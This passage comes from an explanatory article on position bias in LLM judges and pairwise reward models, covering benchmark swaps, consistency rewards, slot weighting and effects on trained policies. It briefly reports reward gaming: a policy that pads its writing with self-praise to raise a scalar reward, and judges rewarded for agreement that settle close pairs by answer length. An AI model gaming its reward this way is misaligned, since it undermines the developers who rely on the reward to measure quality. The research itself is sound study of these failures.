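The correction nearly eliminated DeBERTa's bias on mathematics but made little difference to two of the Skywork models. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, it changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points for the four newer models and lowered DeBERTa's from 26.4% to 24.3%.

A policy trained on multiple-choice questions with such a reward model might learn to favour the first option. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they haven't tested this prediction.

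### Pairwise reward models with the answers swapped

Pairwise reward models can directly favour an answer because of its position. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five of these models on several benchmarks in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They ran each benchmark with its answers in one fixed order, then with every pair reversed. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions. Rubric-ARM, the researchers' own model, writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then checks both answers against it.

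| Reward model | One order | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.7% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 50.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 54.7% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Rubric-RM | 67.2% | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.0% | 71.8% | 71.4% |

RRM-7B looks like the best model in one order and by far the worst in the other. On average it is about as accurate as the two RM-R1 models, whose results hardly change between orders. All three are close to chance accuracy, so a stable score is little evidence that a reward model is accurate.

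The gap between the two orders also depends on how the benchmark arranges its answers. Let f be the share of pairs in which the better answer comes first in the starting order:

gap = (2f − 1) × (accuracy when the better answer is first − accuracy when it is second)

If the better answer comes first in exactly half of the pairs, the gap is zero for every judge, including one that always picks the first slot. A small gap can therefore come from a balanced benchmark rather than an unbiased judge. On PPE-IFEval, however, RRM-7B has a gap of 46 points, which shows that the benchmark is far from balanced. The RM-R1 model built on Qwen has a gap of 4.4 points there, so its slot difference can be at most about 10 points, apart from sampling error. Some of the other benchmarks in the study don't allow such a tight limit. On FollowBench, for example, RRM-7B's gap is only 11 points, which could reflect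 a mild bias or a nearly balanced set of pairs.

### The evaluator that scored 94.9%

A test with a fixed order can make a weak evaluator look excellent. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects such a result from an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator is a small network that uses a language model's activations to score a pair of replies, and a positive score means it favours the first. Its training pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with the two replies swapped at random, but in the test the reply that people had preferred always came first.

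The evaluator picked the preferred reply in 94.9% of the 8,552 test pairs, but in only 19.2% when Kirin swapped the order of the replies. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first.

To find out how much the evaluator had learned about the replies, Kirin splits each score into two parts. Write s(c, r) for the score when the preferred reply c comes before the rejected reply r:

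content part = ½ × [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½ × [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

For example, scores of 2.0 with c first and 0.6 with r first give a content part of 0.7 and an order part of 1.3. The evaluator favours the first reply both times, but more strongly when that reply is c, so the content part is positive and the pair counts as correct. The share of pairs with a positive content part, which Kirin calls the order-independent accuracy, was 64.7%.

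Kirin's earlier check for order effects missed the evaluator's bias, which added 1.26 on average in favour of the first reply. The check swapped the order of the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. That shows that the scores respond to content, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards the first reply, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

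The results after each pass through the training data show how the flaw can mislead a developer.

| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, random order | Order-independent accuracy | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

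The version from the second pass scores highest in the first accuracy column, but it has the strongest order bias and the lowest accuracy in random order. The earlier paper chose that version because of its score. The later "collapse" was the evaluator losing its order bias, but the paper attributed it to the learning-rate schedule.

Dropping the pairs where the evaluator's choice changed with the order would also have made it look more accurate than it was. It chose the same reply in both orders on only about 24% of pairs, and was right on about 79% of those.

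### Random order in training

Shuffling the answers is the simplest way to reduce position bias when training a judge or a pairwise reward model. An answer's position then doesn't predict the correct label, so favoring one position earns no reward on average. Xu and colleagues shuffled the answers when they trained Rubric-ARM, and credit this with reducing its position bias. But they didn't train a version without shuffling, and Rubric-RM, an earlier model trained on worked examples without reinforcement learning, also had fairly little position bias. It is therefore unclear how much shuffling helped.

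Shuffling doesn't guarantee an unbiased model at every stage of training. Kirin's evaluator was trained with random order, but its order bias still grew during the second pass and faded only by the fourth.

How strongly shuffling discourages the bias also depends on the reward. If a judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then on pairs it can't tell apart, always picking the first slot gets the same average reward as tossing a coin, because both are right half the time. The logarithmic penalty used to fit Bradley–Terry models is higher for the biased judge. It averages 1.20 for a judge that always gives the first slot a 90% chance, compared with 0.69 for one that gives each answer 50%.

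### Rewarding agreement across orders

A trainer can also reward the judge for picking the same winner after the two responses swap positions. *J1* (2025), by Whitehouse and colleagues, trains judges built on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for consistency across positions.

For such a reward, the trainer can give a bonus b whenever both verdicts have the same winner, or give 1 only when both verdicts are correct. The table shows both rewards for a pair of answers that the judge can't tell apart, assuming the longer answer is better half the time.

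| What the judge does | Correct verdicts out of two, on average | Average bonus for agreement | Average reward if both must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first slot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 1 | b/2 | 0.25 |
| Picks the longer answer | 1 | b | 0.5 |

All three judges are right half the time, but the one that guesses by length scores highest under both rewards. Agreement can therefore rise without any gain in accuracy, even if the reward requires correct verdicts.

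Training a judge to give the same verdict in both orders could make it a worse source of reward if it learns to settle close pairs by length instead of position. When the order is random, position errors favour each answer equally often and mostly average out. A preference for length favours longer answers in every comparison, so the policy can get a higher reward by writing more. The swap test also stops revealing which pairs the judge can't separate, because its guesses no longer change with the order. A developer can check for this by measuring how often the judge picks the longer answer on close pairs before and after training for agreement.

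But agreement can also make single verdicts more accurate, if the judge already has information that its order bias hides. Between the second and fourth passes, Kirin's evaluator lost its order bias, and its accuracy in random order rose from 57.1% to 65.1%, while its order-independent accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 65.3%. The evaluator was barely better at telling the replies apart, but a single call was now almost as accurate as two.

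A more accurate reward model can even be less consistent. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) built two reward models that judge which of two videos looks better. One judges directly, and the other first reasons through 15 criteria. On the researchers' own benchmark, the reasoning model was slightly more accurate (69.4% against 68.9%), but it changed its verdict on 21.1% of pairs when the order was swapped, compared with 16.4% for the direct model. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra reasoning clearly didn't make the verdicts more consistent.

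Clearer criteria may reduce order effects and improve judges' agreement with people. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested image judges whose preferences differed by 30 to 35 points between the forward and reverse orders. Giving them written criteria, drawn from labelled examples with human guidance, cut the gap to 9 to 10 points. Criteria that the judges wrote without such guidance left it at 28 to 32 points. In the study's main tests, criteria raised the same judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

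### Weighting verdicts by slot

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tried a different correction while training a pairwise reward model for Chinese creative writing. Their model scores each text in a pair from 0 to 10. They began with example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first text about 60% of the time, and kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders. The model trained on these examples still favoured the second text.

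Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs brought the average first-slot rate close to 50%, but the rate still varied from one training batch to the next. The researchers therefore weighted the advantage of each correct verdict by how many verdicts in the batch went the other way:

weight when the better text is first = second-slot verdicts / (batch size / 2)

weight when the better text is second = first-slot verdicts / (batch size / 2)

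If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first slot, a correct verdict for a text in that slot counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for a text in the second slot counts 60/50 = 1.2 times as much, while the penalty for a wrong verdict stays the same.

In Jia and colleagues' plots, the first-slot rate varies visibly less between batches with the weighting than without it. Jia and colleagues do not quantify the weighting's effect on accuracy. Some of the variation is also unrelated to order. A judge that favours neither slot but is right only 57.5% of the time, as theirs was on one test set, would still have a first-slot rate with a standard deviation of about 5 points across balanced batches of 100.

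### From the judge to the policy

During training, an order effect can steer the policy only if an answer's slot is correlated with some property of the answer. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the image model generates two images for each prompt, and the judge compares them in a single call. The model generates both images the same way, so neither slot has better images on average. A preference for one slot therefore adds noise without favouring any kind of image, unless the software sorts the images before the judge compares them.

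Comparing every new answer with a fixed reference is riskier, but the damage depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the new answer always comes first and the bias toward the first answer, β, is 1. An answer that is 0.4 better than the reference wins 80.2% of the time, and one that is 0.4 worse still wins 64.6%. Both look like improvements, but GRPO subtracts the group average, which leaves a difference of 15.6 points between the two answers. Balancing the orders would give the same difference, and an unbiased judge would give 19.7 points, so the bias slows learning here but doesn't change its direction.

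An algorithm that doesn't subtract the average reward can lose much more to order bias. In Jia and colleagues' method, an answer gets 1 for beating a reference and −1 otherwise. The reference is picked at random from the policy's own answers, so the rewards should average zero. If a trainer always showed the new answer first to a judge with a β of 1, the rewards would average 0.46 instead. The method also discards any prompt whose group of rewards averages above 0.6 or below −0.6, because the policy learns little from such a group. With 16 equally good answers per prompt, it would discard about 2% of prompts by chance with an unbiased judge and about a third with the biased one.

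Some researchers use the extra compute needed to judge each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues compare each new answer with the policy's most likely answer and use the share of wins over the two orders as the reward, so an answer that wins in only one order gets 0.5. When they train on stored pairs instead, they keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders.

### What the trained policies show

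Several of these studies also trained policies, but none changed the judge's order effect alone. Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two judges. Its average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 52.3 with RM-R1 and to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM is less sensitive to order than RM-R1, but it is also much more accurate, and that accuracy could explain the whole difference.

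Han and colleagues trained a video model with each of their two reward models. The two video models ranked close together across six automatic evaluations. The one trained with the reasoning reward model, which flips more, had an average rank of 2.17, and the one trained with the direct reward model had 2.33. The two reward models were among the six evaluators.

Jia and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model shouldn't be chosen only because it has no slot bias. Their scalar model can't favour a slot, and it was more accurate than their pairwise model on all four benchmarks, including 64.7% against 57.5% on creative writing. Yet when they trained an untuned language model on the scalar rewards, the resulting policy learned to pad its texts with long explanations of how good they were, and some of its output became unreadable. It scored 2.83 on the researchers' writing test, compared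 with 3.84 for the policy trained on pairwise rewards.

The two policies also used different training algorithms, so the type of reward model may not be the only cause. The contrast was smaller when both policies started from a model that could already write well. In a human comparison on 166 tasks, the pairwise version won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a lead that could be due to chance.

### The experiment that is needed

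Published experiments that measure how a judge's order bias affects the trained policy, with everything else held constant, are hard to find. Such an experiment would be better with one judge than with two, because two real judges differ in many ways besides order bias. It could take an accurate judge that reports probabilities, average its log-odds over both orders to remove its own position effect, and then add a chosen β to the log-odds of whichever answer is shown first.

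The researchers would train the same starting model under five conditions:

| β | Which answer comes first | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | Baseline |
| 1 | Random | Slower learning in the same direction |
| 1 | Both orders, averaged | Slightly slower learning, with less noise per pair |
| 1 | The shorter answer, in 80% of pairs | Shorter answers than the baseline |
| 1 | The longer answer, in 80% of pairs | Longer answers than the baseline |

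The last two conditions are the most informative. They use the same judge, β and prompts, so a consistent difference in length between the two policies would have to come from order. In the labels, the favoured length would win 63.9% of comparisons between equally good answers, as P did against Q. Reinforcement learning could weaken that preference, or amplify it as the policy produces more answers of the favoured length.

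Each condition needs several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can end up with different policies. The researchers should also test both a scalar reward model fitted to the labels and the judge's verdicts used directly as rewards, since the fitted model may smooth out some of the noise. People should compare the final policies' answers, or a different judge should compare each pair in both orders, because the evaluation could otherwise add its own order effect.
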